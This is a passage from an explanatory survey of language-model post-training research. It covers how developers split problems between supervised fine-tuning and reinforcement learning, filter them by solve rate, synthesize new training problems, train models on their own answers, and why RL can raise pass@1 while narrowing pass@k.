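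RL can still help after SFT on the same data, as *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) shows with a model that outlines the objects in a picture. One pass of SFT on the RL data improved the model's results on crowded images but made it outline many objects twice, and the average number of outlines per image rose from 182 to 248. GRPO on the same data then improved results at every level of difficulty and removed the repetition. SFT had left obvious mistakes for RL to correct, so the benefit of RL seems to depend on whether the model still makes mistakes on a problem, rather than whether it has seen the problem before.

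*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports this view by linking RL's gains on new problems to the phase before the training reward levels off. That phase is short if SFT has already brought the reward close to its maximum.

Su and colleagues also cite earlier work that found SFT memorizes while RL generalizes, but that finding is disputed. Because the two methods often learn from different data, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) re-examines the finding by matching the SFT data to the problems and correct rollouts used in RL.

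### What developers do

According to Su and colleagues, most published pipelines draw SFT and RL problems from the same pool without accounting for overlap. But several developers have explicit rules about overlap.

The best-known example is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen team began with a "cold start", a short SFT stage that taught the model to reason at length. For RL, they then chose 3,995 problems that were absent from the cold start, learnable by the model and as challenging as possible, and that together covered a broad range of subjects. In 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1%, but there was no comparison run that reused cold-start problems.

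The team kept the cold start small because it wanted to teach basic patterns of reasoning without pushing for high scores, so that RL would have more room to improve the model. It gives no separate reason for the rule against reuse, but keeping the problems separate serves the same purpose.

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with 22,174 math problems and discarded most of the easy ones, which left 14,186. They removed the 3,527 that were also in their SFT set and used the remaining 10,659 for RL. Without this step, a quarter of the RL problems would have been repeats, close to the 30% condition in the overlap experiment, and about three-quarters of the 4,742 different problems in the SFT set would have appeared again in RL.

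The team probably didn't separate the two sets of problems completely. Before SFT, the model was trained in another stage to compare pairs of solutions and judge which was more trustworthy. The problems for that stage came from the same source as the RL problems, and the team describes removing only those in the SFT set. The model had therefore probably already seen some RL problems with their reference answers. This may matter less than ordinary overlap because the model learned to write the comparison, not the solutions. The version with the extra stage still had the best average math score after RL at all three sizes of Qwen3 tested.

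The same paper reports a less favorable result with a much larger SFT set of 79,836 examples, most of them solutions to problems from that shared source. After RL, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9% on math tests with this set and 67.2% with the small one. Overlap may have contributed to the lower score, but the two sets also differed in size and in the number of solutions per problem.

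Other teams divide one pool in different ways. *VeriGraph* (2026), on training models to analyze data, takes its SFT and RL questions from the same pool but uses no question for both. *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving* (2025) splits a standard training set at random, which is simple and should also make the two parts about equally difficult.

*InSight-doc* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about long documents. It turns successful attempts into SFT examples and puts the remaining hard questions into the RL pool, along with questions the documents cannot answer. It also removes any overlap between the pool and the SFT data. This split makes good use of a limited supply of questions, because SFT needs a correct answer to imitate, while RL can use a question that no model has answered reliably yet.

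### Why some pipelines reuse problems

Good problems with reliable checks are expensive. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, collected answers from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build RL tasks. Several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A realistic copy of a complex product such as Slack, in which a model can practice many tasks, may cost around $300,000.

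Buyers use these tasks for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as reinforcement learning (RL). They have a model attempt a task, keep a successful attempt and train on it. One interviewee said this use was growing, especially for teaching models to alternate between reasoning and using tools. SFT needs only one good attempt, so it suits tasks where success is easy to produce but hard to score reliably with an automatic method. A startup founder said that developers trailing the leaders often prefer SFT because large-scale RL is hard to set up. These accounts show that the same task can serve both methods, but they don't show that the same model is usually trained on it in both stages.

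The order of the stages also matters. After its main RL stage, the Qwen team had the RL-trained model answer the cold-start problems. The team then used the successful answers in another round of SFT, to preserve what the model had learned while teaching it to answer without reasoning first. This reuse didn't weaken the RL stage, which had already finished. Upstage fed successful answers from early RL runs back into SFT, which is less clearly safe because any later RL on those problems would start from answers the model had already practiced.

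Some teams choose RL problems by testing the model instead of checking where each problem came from. *Reflect to Inform* (2026) ran its fine-tuned model on the training questions and discarded those the model had mastered and those it could not solve at all. *AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) ran its fine-tuned model eight times on each candidate problem and dropped those the model solved every time, which left about 42,000.

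Testing the model on each candidate problem is a more direct way to find out whether it can still learn from that problem than checking whether the problem was in the SFT data. This method keeps SFT problems that the model still often gets wrong and removes new ones that it always solves. But it requires generating several answers to every candidate, while comparing two lists of problems takes almost no compute. The *VeriGraph* pipeline uses both methods, first excluding SFT questions and then testing the model on the rest.

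A small cold start reduces the risk from reuse in another way. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful attempts at a sample of 1,000 tasks, mainly to teach it the format for using tools. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose only from 8.6% to 11.2%. A model at that level still fails most tasks of this kind, so groups in which every attempt succeeds are unlikely to be its main problem.

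Developers can also make a problem useful again once the model gets it right on every attempt. Yang and colleagues asked the model to write two deliberately wrong solutions to each such problem and added them to six correct ones. The rewards in the group then differed, so the advantages were no longer zero. Average scores were 2.6 points higher for the 1.7B model and 2.5 points higher for the 4B model than with ordinary GRPO on the same easy problems. Rewording the problems lowered the average for both models. The team argues that reusing easy problems will become more valuable as models improve, because hard problems take expert effort to write and check.

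### Keeping test problems out of training

Developers also remove problems that appear in the tests they will use to judge the model, but for a different reason. If a model has trained on a test problem, its score overstates how well it will do on new ones. Overlap between the SFT and RL problems makes the RL stage less effective but leaves the test score valid. Developers can remove one kind of overlap without removing the other.

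Luo and colleagues checked both their SFT and RL problems against the competition problems they used for testing. They looked for shared runs of four words and for similar meanings, to catch reworded copies too. This protects the test scores, but it doesn't stop the same problem from appearing in both SFT and RL. Using public collections with different names doesn't guarantee that the two sets don't overlap, either. Su and colleagues found that 15% to 20% of one of their four collections duplicated material from two of the others.

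They removed duplicates by computing a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes. This finds exact copies but misses a problem with new names or numbers, which is what a generator produces when a developer asks for variations on existing problems. A set like TinyMATH, with 100 imitations of each original problem, could pass this check even if variations of the same problem ended up in both the SFT and RL data. How much such near-copies weaken RL is an open question. SFT on a variation teaches the model the method but not the exact answer, so the effect is probably smaller than with exact copies, unless the problems are so alike that learning one lets the model solve the others every time.

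## Which problems and answers suit each stage?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs good worked answers that the model can learn from, so it can use problems the model rarely solves. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a reliable way to check answers and problems that the model solves some of the time. Developers can sort problems by how often their own model solves them, but these rates change as the model improves. The choice of SFT data also affects how much RL can add, and the data that gives the best scores after SFT doesn't always give the best final model. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics.

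### Sorting problems by solve rate

*Learning What to Learn* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned problems to stages by how often the student solves them. The researchers had two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, try each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K 64 times.

| Solve rate | Problems for Qwen | Problems for Llama | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 2,616 | 3,504 | RL only |
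| 25% to 75% | 2,869 | 2,784 | SFT, then RL |
| Below 25% | 1,988 | 1,185 | SFT with edited answers, then RL if the model solves them at least once |

The large number of attempts makes the labels more reliable. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all of 8 attempts 66% of the time, but all of 64 attempts only 4% of the time.

A stronger model wrote the SFT answers. In a preliminary test with equal amounts of text, training on the medium problems and then the hard ones gave the best pass@8, and training on the hard ones alone gave the worst. The team suspected that the solutions to hard problems were too long and skipped too much for such small student models, so they split each solution into steps and scored every step in three ways: how much worse the solution is without it, how big a jump it makes from the previous steps, and how improbable its wording is under the student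 model. A program used the scores to decide whether to keep, shorten, expand, drop or simplify the step.

After SFT, the student model tried the problems again, and those it never solved were left out of RL. For each unsolved problem, the teacher took one of the student's more promising wrong answers, identified the first mistake, and wrote a hint, a correct next step and a short new solution. The student then trained on these corrections in another round of SFT, followed by more RL.

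After two rounds, average accuracy on five tests rose from 39.4% to 49.7% for Qwen and from 16.2% to 48.5% for Llama. GRPO alone reached 44.1% and 39.2%. The Llama gain is probably inflated, because the untrained model scored only 1.5% on a multiple-choice logic test, far below chance. It presumably failed to write its answers in the expected format.

Editing the answers mattered more than moving the problems. Using the teacher's original solutions to the hard problems instead of the edited ones lowered final accuracy by 5.7 points for Qwen and 8.4 points for Llama. In a separate comparison, leaving unsolved problems out of RL added 2.0 and 2.4 points, and returning them to SFT with corrections added another 1.1 and 1.4. The experiment doesn't show that medium problems belong in SFT, because He and colleagues did not try saving them for RL, which can learn most from them.

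### When a solution makes the model worse

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found that returning unsolved problems to SFT, where a model trains on somebody else's solutions, can backfire. The paper compared several ways to train on 256 competition problems that Qwen3 4B Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each.

Their own method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), uses a human solution only as a hint. The prompt contains the opening of the solution and tells the model to continue from there. The team chose the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once, and used a random short one if none did. RL then rewards the model's own continuation. Half of the prompts have no hint, so the model also practices solving the problems unaided.

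| Training | Hard problems: pass@1 | Hard problems: pass@16 | AIME 2025: pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| RL on hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| SFT on human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| SFT on human openings completed by the model | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| RL with hints (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| RL on hard problems and 1,000 easier ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
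| POPE and 1,000 easier problems | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

The hard problems are the training problems themselves, without hints, so only the AIME column measures performance on new problems. SFT on human solutions made the model much worse on AIME than it was before training. According to Qu and colleagues, many passes through the solutions make the model memorize them, which lowers its entropy and leaves RL with few alternatives to explore. If training stops early, the model doesn't write reliably in either its own style or the human one. When Qu and colleagues ran RL after SFT on the completed openings, entropy stayed low and the model solved far fewer hard problems than it did with POPE.

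The conflict with the results of He and colleagues is probably smaller than it looks. Their students were tiny models learning school mathematics from solutions edited to suit them. Qwen3 4B Instruct already reasoned at length in its own way, which is very different from the solutions people write for competition problems. SFT did less damage when the model had written most of the solution itself. An unsolved problem therefore seems suitable for SFT only if its solution is close to something the student could have written.

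With easier problems added, RL improved the model on problems it could already solve, but progress on the hard ones nearly stopped. The easier problems still raised AIME accuracy by 12 points, far more than the hints did. A developer who cares mainly about tests like AIME would lose little by leaving out the hardest problems.

### Turning unsolvable problems into useful ones

Even a large collection can contain few problems that suit RL. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combined about 78,000 mathematics problems from public sources and had GPT-OSS-120B try each one eight times. The model solved about 81.5% of them every time and never solved 6.3%, which left only 12.2% with mixed results.

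These labels depend on the test conditions. In a subset without most of the easiest problems, raising the answer limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems the model never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%, so many of the failures were unfinished answers.

Filtering can find the problems with mixed results but can't make more of them. Lu and colleagues instead used the unsolved problems as patterns for new ones:

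1. A strong teacher model solves the problem, and the team keeps the solution if its final answer is correct.
2. The teacher breaks the problem into as many as three easier ones, and may break those down again.
3. The team gives a student model the easier problems with their solutions, and keeps the breakdown only if they help it solve the original.
4. The teacher writes harder variations on the smallest problems and combines them into a new problem with the same structure as the original.
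5. The target model tries the new problem eight times. The team keeps it if the results are mixed and at least one correct answer finishes within the length limit.

For example, a question about seating plans with two restrictions might become two questions with one restriction each. The teacher would change both and combine them into a new question, perhaps about timetables, that again has two restrictions to satisfy at once.

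This method produced at least one usable new problem for 74.7% of about 1,250 unsolved problems, compared with 43.8% when the teacher wrote variations directly. Those variations also tended to be shallow, such as the same problem with different numbers.

The table shows GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy after RL on different training sets, all with a limit of 16,000 tokens during training. The first three columns give its average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks with different token limits at test time, and the last gives its accuracy on 47 harder competition problems.

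| Training problems | 16,000 tokens | 24,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Harder problems, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 72.5% | 75.9% | 16.2% |
| Existing problems with mixed results | 67.1% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 18.9% |
| Direct variations | 66.4% | 72.5% | 75.6% | 20.6% |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.6% | 73.5% | 77.4% | 27.1% |

In the main comparison, training on the full collection raised the average score at the 16,000-token limit by only 1.1 points. MagicBeanStalk raised it by more than 8 points, but its advantage over the untrained model shrank to 1.5 points at 32,000 tokens. Much of the gain at 16,000 tokens probably came from the model learning to finish within the limit. The result on the harder problems is better evidence that the model learned new mathematics, although 47 problems is a small test.

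The method relies on several expensive teacher models, and the team didn't try to minimize the cost. Its answer keys also contain errors. Three other models checked the answers to 150 of the new mathematics problems. They unanimously rejected 8% of the answers, and a majority confirmed only 80%, though some of the rejected answers may have been correct.

The approach may be most valuable where good problems are scarce. The team made about 14,200 usable problems from 340 expert questions about corporate credit agreements. RL on these problems raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 32.4% to 39.3% on one finance benchmark and from 65.9% to 68.3% on another.

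### SFT scores can mislead

Developers often choose between sets of SFT data by testing the model right after SFT. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, checked whether the best model at that point is still best after RL. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and scored them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

Repeating the same data often raised scores after SFT without raising them after RL. Mistral NeMo 12B's SFT score kept improving for up to four epochs (passes through the data), but its score after RL stopped rising beyond two epochs of SFT. In another comparison, Llama 3 8B trained on more varied, unrepeated SFT data scored about 5 points lower on a set of MATH problems before RL, but about 6 points higher after it.

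Repeating data too many times causes trouble, but some repetition can help. For the same amount of SFT, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

Models trained on the shortest examples also improved quickly during SFT but finished well behind those trained on a random selection. Kang and colleagues suggest that short answers are easy to learn because they resemble what the model already writes, so it learns less from them. With Qwen3 4B, every set of SFT data raised the score before RL, but several left the model worse after RL than if it had skipped SFT. Sets that included the longest answers improved the score after RL.

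Pass@64 and the loss on held-out SFT examples predicted the final result better. Pass@64 measures the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts, and so how often RL has a correct answer to reinforce. The loss rises when the model memorizes its training data. Across Llama models trained with different amounts and repetitions of SFT data, the correlation between their ranking after SFT and their ranking after RL was 0.75 using ordinary accuracy, 0.95 using pass@64 and 0.94 using the loss. When the models were trained on different selections of data, using pass@64 instead of accuracy raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.94 for Llama and from 0.70 to 0.98 for Mistral. The loss isn't useful in that case, because it also depends on how closely each selection resembles the held-out examples.

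These predictions take little compute compared with RL runs that can last five days, though making 64 or more attempts at every test problem can also require a lot of compute when the answers are long. The study covers only mathematics and GRPO.

### More problems or more answers

A developer with a fixed budget for SFT data can collect more problems or generate more answers to each one. NVIDIA compared these options in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team made seven sets of mathematics and programming examples, with 36,000 to 2.2 million items. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, and the student was Qwen2.5-Math 7B. They then fitted this formula to the results:

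accuracy = a · log₂(number of problems) + b · log₂(answers per problem) + c

The estimates were 4.8 for a and 2.6 for b, which suggests that adding problems helped more. This is weak evidence, because the team fitted three constants to only seven data sets, and the first four sets had just one answer per problem. The team also rescaled both quantities before fitting, so the estimates compare typical changes within these seven sets and don't show whether doubling the problems is better than doubling the answers.

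When the team kept the problems about the same but nearly doubled the number of answers to each, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 41.3% to 49.3%. Extra answers are therefore a good option for a developer who has run out of new problems.

The added answers may be more useful if their reasoning differs. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by turning written solutions into algebra, rearranging them with rules such as a(b + c) = ab + ac, and turning them back into words. In the museum problem, 2 × 12 + 3 × 6 could become (4 + 3) × 6. A program checks each new version, so the variations don't introduce arithmetic errors. Models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were more accurate after GRPO when their SFT data included these variations rather than paraphrases. Many of the variations would not count as different approaches under Lee and colleagues' stricter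 definition, so even small changes to the steps may help.

The NVIDIA team found that stronger SFT models remained stronger after RL, although the gap between two of them on AIME 2024 shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6. These results seem to contradict Kang and colleagues, but the stronger model had more SFT data, and the team trained each version until its accuracy leveled off. A high SFT score may be a good sign for performance after RL when it comes from more data and a bad one when it comes from extra repetition. The NVIDIA comparison included only three starting models.

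The sampling temperature during RL affected how much the model benefited from its SFT training. In one RL stage, the model scored 67.6% on AIME 2024 at a temperature of 0.85, compared with 64.6% at 0.6 and 65.3% at 1.0. A low temperature limits exploration, and a high one produces more wrong answers at the start. A developer who uses the same temperature for every SFT model may therefore underestimate some of them.

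### How much SFT before RL?

In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed total of eight training epochs between SFT and RL. Their models answered questions about DNA and about which genes to target with drugs. The team tested them on familiar material and on biological pathways or diseases absent from training.

One to three epochs of SFT followed by RL generally gave the best results on unfamiliar material. In the DNA task, the best accuracy on such material was about 78%, while eight epochs of SFT alone gave 71% for Qwen3 1.7B and 68% for a Gemma model. RL alone also did worse than combining the two, so the models needed some SFT first. More SFT often helped on familiar material.

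This split divides epochs, not computing power or money. An epoch of RL takes much more computing power than an epoch of SFT, because the model has to write several answers to every question. With a fixed amount of computing power, the best split might include more SFT.

### Does SFT memorize while RL generalizes?

Chu and colleagues popularized this contrast in 2025 with experiments that changed a task's rules between training and testing. Fesser and colleagues found a similar pattern in biology. Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on familiar pathways rose from about 68% to 90% as they increased SFT on the DNA task from 1 epoch to 16. Its accuracy on unfamiliar pathways peaked at about 73% after two to four epochs and fell to 68% by epoch 32. Adding RL after SFT improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar material.

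Other results from the same study don't fit the slogan. On a protein task with a single epoch of SFT, increasing the number of examples from 4,000 to 20,000 doubled the model's score on unfamiliar species, from 0.11 to 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect. SFT can therefore generalize when the data is varied. Even repetition can help on new problems, since the NVIDIA models kept improving on competition mathematics until about the fifth epoch.

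The usual comparison also trains SFT and RL on different answers, a problem that *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* addresses. The POPE results suggest that the source of the answers matters, since SFT did less harm when the model had written most of each solution. But that version still scored 11 points below plain RL on AIME, perhaps because in RL the model also learns from wrong answers and keeps generating new answers as it changes.

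The slogan therefore seems to describe many epochs of SFT on a small set of unfamiliar-looking answers better than it describes SFT in general.

### Moving problems between stages

Problems need to be sorted by difficulty more than once, because a problem that is hard before SFT may be easy after it. The Olmo 3 team filtered its RL problems using the model that RL would start from, so the labels reflected what that model could already do. The NVIDIA team continued filtering during RL. In one programming stage, it removed problems that the model had solved on every attempt in the previous epoch. For a later part of the mathematics training, it kept only about 2,500 hard problems.

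Data can also move from RL back to SFT. Upstage did this for Solar Open by adding early RL answers to the SFT data, which gives the model more practice on problems it can already solve. The corrections that He and colleagues sent back to SFT instead help the model with problems it can't solve.

Sorting problems repeatedly takes a lot of compute. Testing each of GSM8K's training problems 64 times requires about 478,000 answers, and the results apply to only one version of one model. Using fewer attempts takes less compute but mislabels more problems. When Lu and colleagues gave the original GPT-OSS-120B another eight tries at the problems it had never solved, it solved 9.5% of them at least once without further training.

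## What happens when a model trains on its own answers?

A model can improve by training on its own answers, sometimes even when nobody checks them. Without a check, the model seems to improve by becoming more reliable at what it can already do. Reinforcement learning (RL) adds a check, so the model also learns which of its answers were right. RL makes the first answer much more likely to be correct, but long training runs often reduce the number of problems a model can solve within hundreds of attempts at each. Researchers still disagree about whether RL can also teach a model to solve problems it previously couldn't. All these methods use problems that the model did not write.

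### Sample, select, train

The methods share a loop in which the model writes one or more answers to each problem, a rule filters them, and the model trains on the ones that remain. STaR, the 2022 method, keeps the worked solutions that reach the correct final answer, fine-tunes the model on them, and uses the improved model to write a new set.

Suppose a model solves the museum ticket problem 25% of the time. Of eight solutions, two reach 42, and fine-tuning on those two makes similar solutions more likely. The model wrote all of this training text, but the answer key added information the model lacked about which two solutions were right. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information. At a success rate of 25% it carries 0.81 bits on average, and at 0% or 100% it carries none, because the result is already certain.

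Selecting only correct solutions can also skew the data toward easier problems. If the model solves one problem in all eight attempts and another in only one of eight, keeping every correct solution gives the easier problem eight times as many examples.

Other versions of the loop have no answer key. The model can check its own answers, which helps only if it is better at recognizing a right answer than at writing one. Or it can train on everything it writes, but then the data contains no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from something else.

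### Training on unchecked answers

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a team at Apple fine-tuned a model on its own code without checking whether the code was correct. The model wrote one program for each of about 10,000 programming-contest problems. The team discarded empty responses and single-line stubs, then trained the model on the rest without running any of the programs.

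The sampling settings were unusual. For Qwen3 30B Instruct, the team used a temperature of 1.6, which makes the token probabilities more equal. They then kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each step (top-k sampling) and applied top-p sampling to those with p = 0.8. After training, the model answered the test problems at a temperature of 0.9 with the same top-k and top-p settings. The table shows its results on LiveCodeBench v6.

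| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Easy | 84.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 46.8% | 61.0% | 56.8% | 76.4% |
| Hard | 18.3% | 33.6% | 31.1% | 54.1% |

The gains were largest on hard problems, and pass@5 rose more than pass@1, so the model did not simply converge on one answer. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points in pass@1. The original 30B model's pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% across a range of temperatures, so better sampling settings alone could not match the gains from training.

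Zhang and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the name of a variable the program has already defined. At a "fork", several tokens could begin a good solution, for example one that uses a loop or one that uses recursion. A low temperature avoids errors at locks but reduces variety at forks, and a high temperature does the opposite. The same conflict makes it hard to get varied topics and correct arithmetic from one temperature setting.

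Training on the filtered samples treats the two positions differently. At a lock, the sampling limits remove nearly everything except the right token, so the model learns to make it even more likely. At a fork, several good options survive, and the high temperature evens them out. The training loss at each position reflects both effects:

loss = −log K + (1 − T)·H + T·D + constant

Here K is the total probability that the model in training gives to the surviving tokens, H is a form of entropy among those tokens, and D measures how far the model departs from the original over them. Reducing the loss raises K, which removes unlikely tokens. When T is above 1, the factor (1 − T) is negative, so reducing the loss also favors higher entropy among the surviving tokens.

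The team illustrated this with a toy task in which success requires passing one fork and three locks. With unrestricted sampling, the original model picks the right token at each lock 75% of the time, so it passes all three 42% of the time. After self-distillation, these figures rise to 94.8% and 85%. The probability of choosing the right option at the fork changes little, from 14.8% to 16.9%.

A deliberately bad data set is the best evidence that correct programs are not the main source of the gain. The team raised the temperature to 2.0 and removed the sampling limits. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and others turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. Training on this text still raised pass@1 to 48.1% and pass@5 to 64.0%, provided the sampling limits were on during the test. The useful information in self-distillation therefore seems to come from the sampling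 settings, which build in the assumption that very unlikely tokens are usually mistakes.

The headline result may be slightly too high. LiveCodeBench v6 has only 131 problems, and the team also used it to explore temperature settings. On an older set of 374 problems, the 30B model gained 8.5 points. Smaller models also got worse at some other tasks. Qwen3 4B Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell programming, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the 2024 AIME, where it often wrote a program when the answer should have been a number. The two larger Qwen models stayed within about two points of their original scores on nearly all such tests.

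### When the model checks its own answers

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) keeps the selection step but gives the job to the model itself. The researchers took about 88,000 questions in math, science and programming, ignored the answers supplied with them, and had Qwen3 models write up to eight answers to each. The same model then examined every answer in three ways:

1. It guesses the question from the answer alone, then compares its guess with the real question.
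2. It looks for errors of fact, arithmetic or logic.
3. It judges whether the answer is complete and correct.

In the strictest version, each check runs five times and the answer has to pass every time. The model then trains on the first accepted answer to each question. The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B, including those for a version trained on unfiltered answers.

| Test | Before | Unfiltered answers | Self-checked answers |
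|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (math) | 59.3% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT February 2025 (math) | 39.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5% | 36.4% | 41.9% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 16.7 points in math, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in programming, but each figure is the sum of the gains on two tests. The average gains per test are 8.4, 5.6 and 4.2 points.

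The evidence for self-checking is strongest in programming, where training on unfiltered answers made the model worse. In math, the 8.4-point gain may be partly luck, because it was the best of nine results. Lee and Liang tried nine combinations of how many answers the model wrote and how often it repeated the checks. The other eight raised the math average by only 1.5 to 4.4 points, compared with 2.4 for unfiltered answers. The best combination also did best on a separate group of math tests, but by a much smaller margin. In science, five of the nine combinations did worse than unfiltered answers.

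Stricter checking helped only when the model wrote enough answers. With one answer per question, repeating each check five times gave the smallest math gain, probably because too few examples passed. A single prompt asking whether the answer was correct gave a gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the three-part check. Keeping all the accepted answers to a question also gave 4.9, so keeping more data of this kind can reduce the gain. Repeating a check can remove random errors, but a model that has learned something false will probably accept the same mistake every time.

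A model can also check its own answers while it is in use. The 4B model scored 68.0% and 45.3% on the two math tests when it generated and checked several answers to each problem, but this took up to 168 calls per problem. Training on checked answers gave slightly higher scores with only one call per problem.

Different sampling settings may explain why the two papers seem to disagree about unfiltered programming answers. Lee and Liang used a temperature of 0.8 and p = 0.95, which removes fewer unlikely tokens than the other paper's settings and makes the probabilities of the likely ones less equal. In the formula above, a temperature below 1 also reverses the sign of the entropy term, so training favors less variety at forks. The researchers also used different versions of Qwen3, which may also contribute to the disagreement.

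### Reinforcement learning as selection

RL repeats the loop with new answers after each update. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a special case of RL in which the answers come from a fixed data set and every one has an advantage of 1. Conversely, if RL used a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, without subtracting the group average, it would amount to fine-tuning on the model's latest correct answers. GRPO does subtract the average, which also makes wrong answers less likely.

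A model that trains on its own answers gets more practice at the solutions it already produces most often. Suppose it solves a problem correctly with algebra 20% of the time and with a diagram 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning will then reward about ten times as many algebra solutions as diagram solutions, which makes algebra even more common in the next batch. The diagram method can eventually disappear, even though nothing in the reward favors algebra. The model's entropy falls during this process, and it may start low if the preceding supervised fine-tuning went on too long.

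### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, the model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time but B only once in 10,000 attempts.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 16.0% | 41.9% | 63.6% | 99.7% |
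| After RL | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 51.3% |

With 256 attempts, the original model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will probably solve only A.

It is less obvious why RL would make B harder, since it never rewards a wrong answer. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that ideal training would not do so. If training could take every possible answer into account, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the new success rate would be

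p_new = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is higher than p unless p is 0 or 1. With β = 0.2, for example, the success rate on B would rise from 2% to 75%.

Real training samples only a few answers at a time. A group of eight attempts at B has an 85% chance (0.98^8) of containing no correct answer, in which case GRPO learns nothing from the group. Meanwhile, training on problems like A keeps changing the same weights. If those changes make the rare solution to B less likely before RL has reinforced it often enough, it may never appear in training again.

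Zhou tested a remedy on Qwen2.5 7B. The original model first tries each problem eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, the new model trains on the problem with ordinary GRPO. Otherwise, training only penalizes the new model for moving away from the original model's answers to that problem. Across three runs, this method beat ordinary GRPO on both pass@1 and the number of problems solved within 256 attempts. The losses under ordinary GRPO were concentrated on problems the original model rarely solved, as the theory predicts.

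### Evidence that RL narrows what a model can solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) largely started the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL) in math, programming and visual reasoning. The RL versions did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually passed them as the number of attempts grew. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

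They also followed Qwen2.5 7B through a GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows its scores on other problems from the same collection and on a sample of 500 MATH problems.

| Training steps | Competition: pass@1 | Competition: pass@256 | MATH: pass@1 | MATH: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
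| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement came before most of the narrowing. On the competition problems, pass@1 rose 15 points in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose another 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. RL does not always narrow the model from the start, since with three other RL algorithms, pass@256 after the initial training was level with the base model's or slightly higher.

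The lists of solved problems show the same tendency. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model alone solved four and the RL version alone solved one. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's success. The researchers read its solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and for 24 of them they found at least one solution with valid reasoning.

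Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that all the reasoning in the RL models' answers was already present in the base models. This is less certain. They showed that the base model assigns high probability to the RL model's answers, but they tested only two AIME problems. A solution can also combine familiar steps in a way that the base model would almost never produce.

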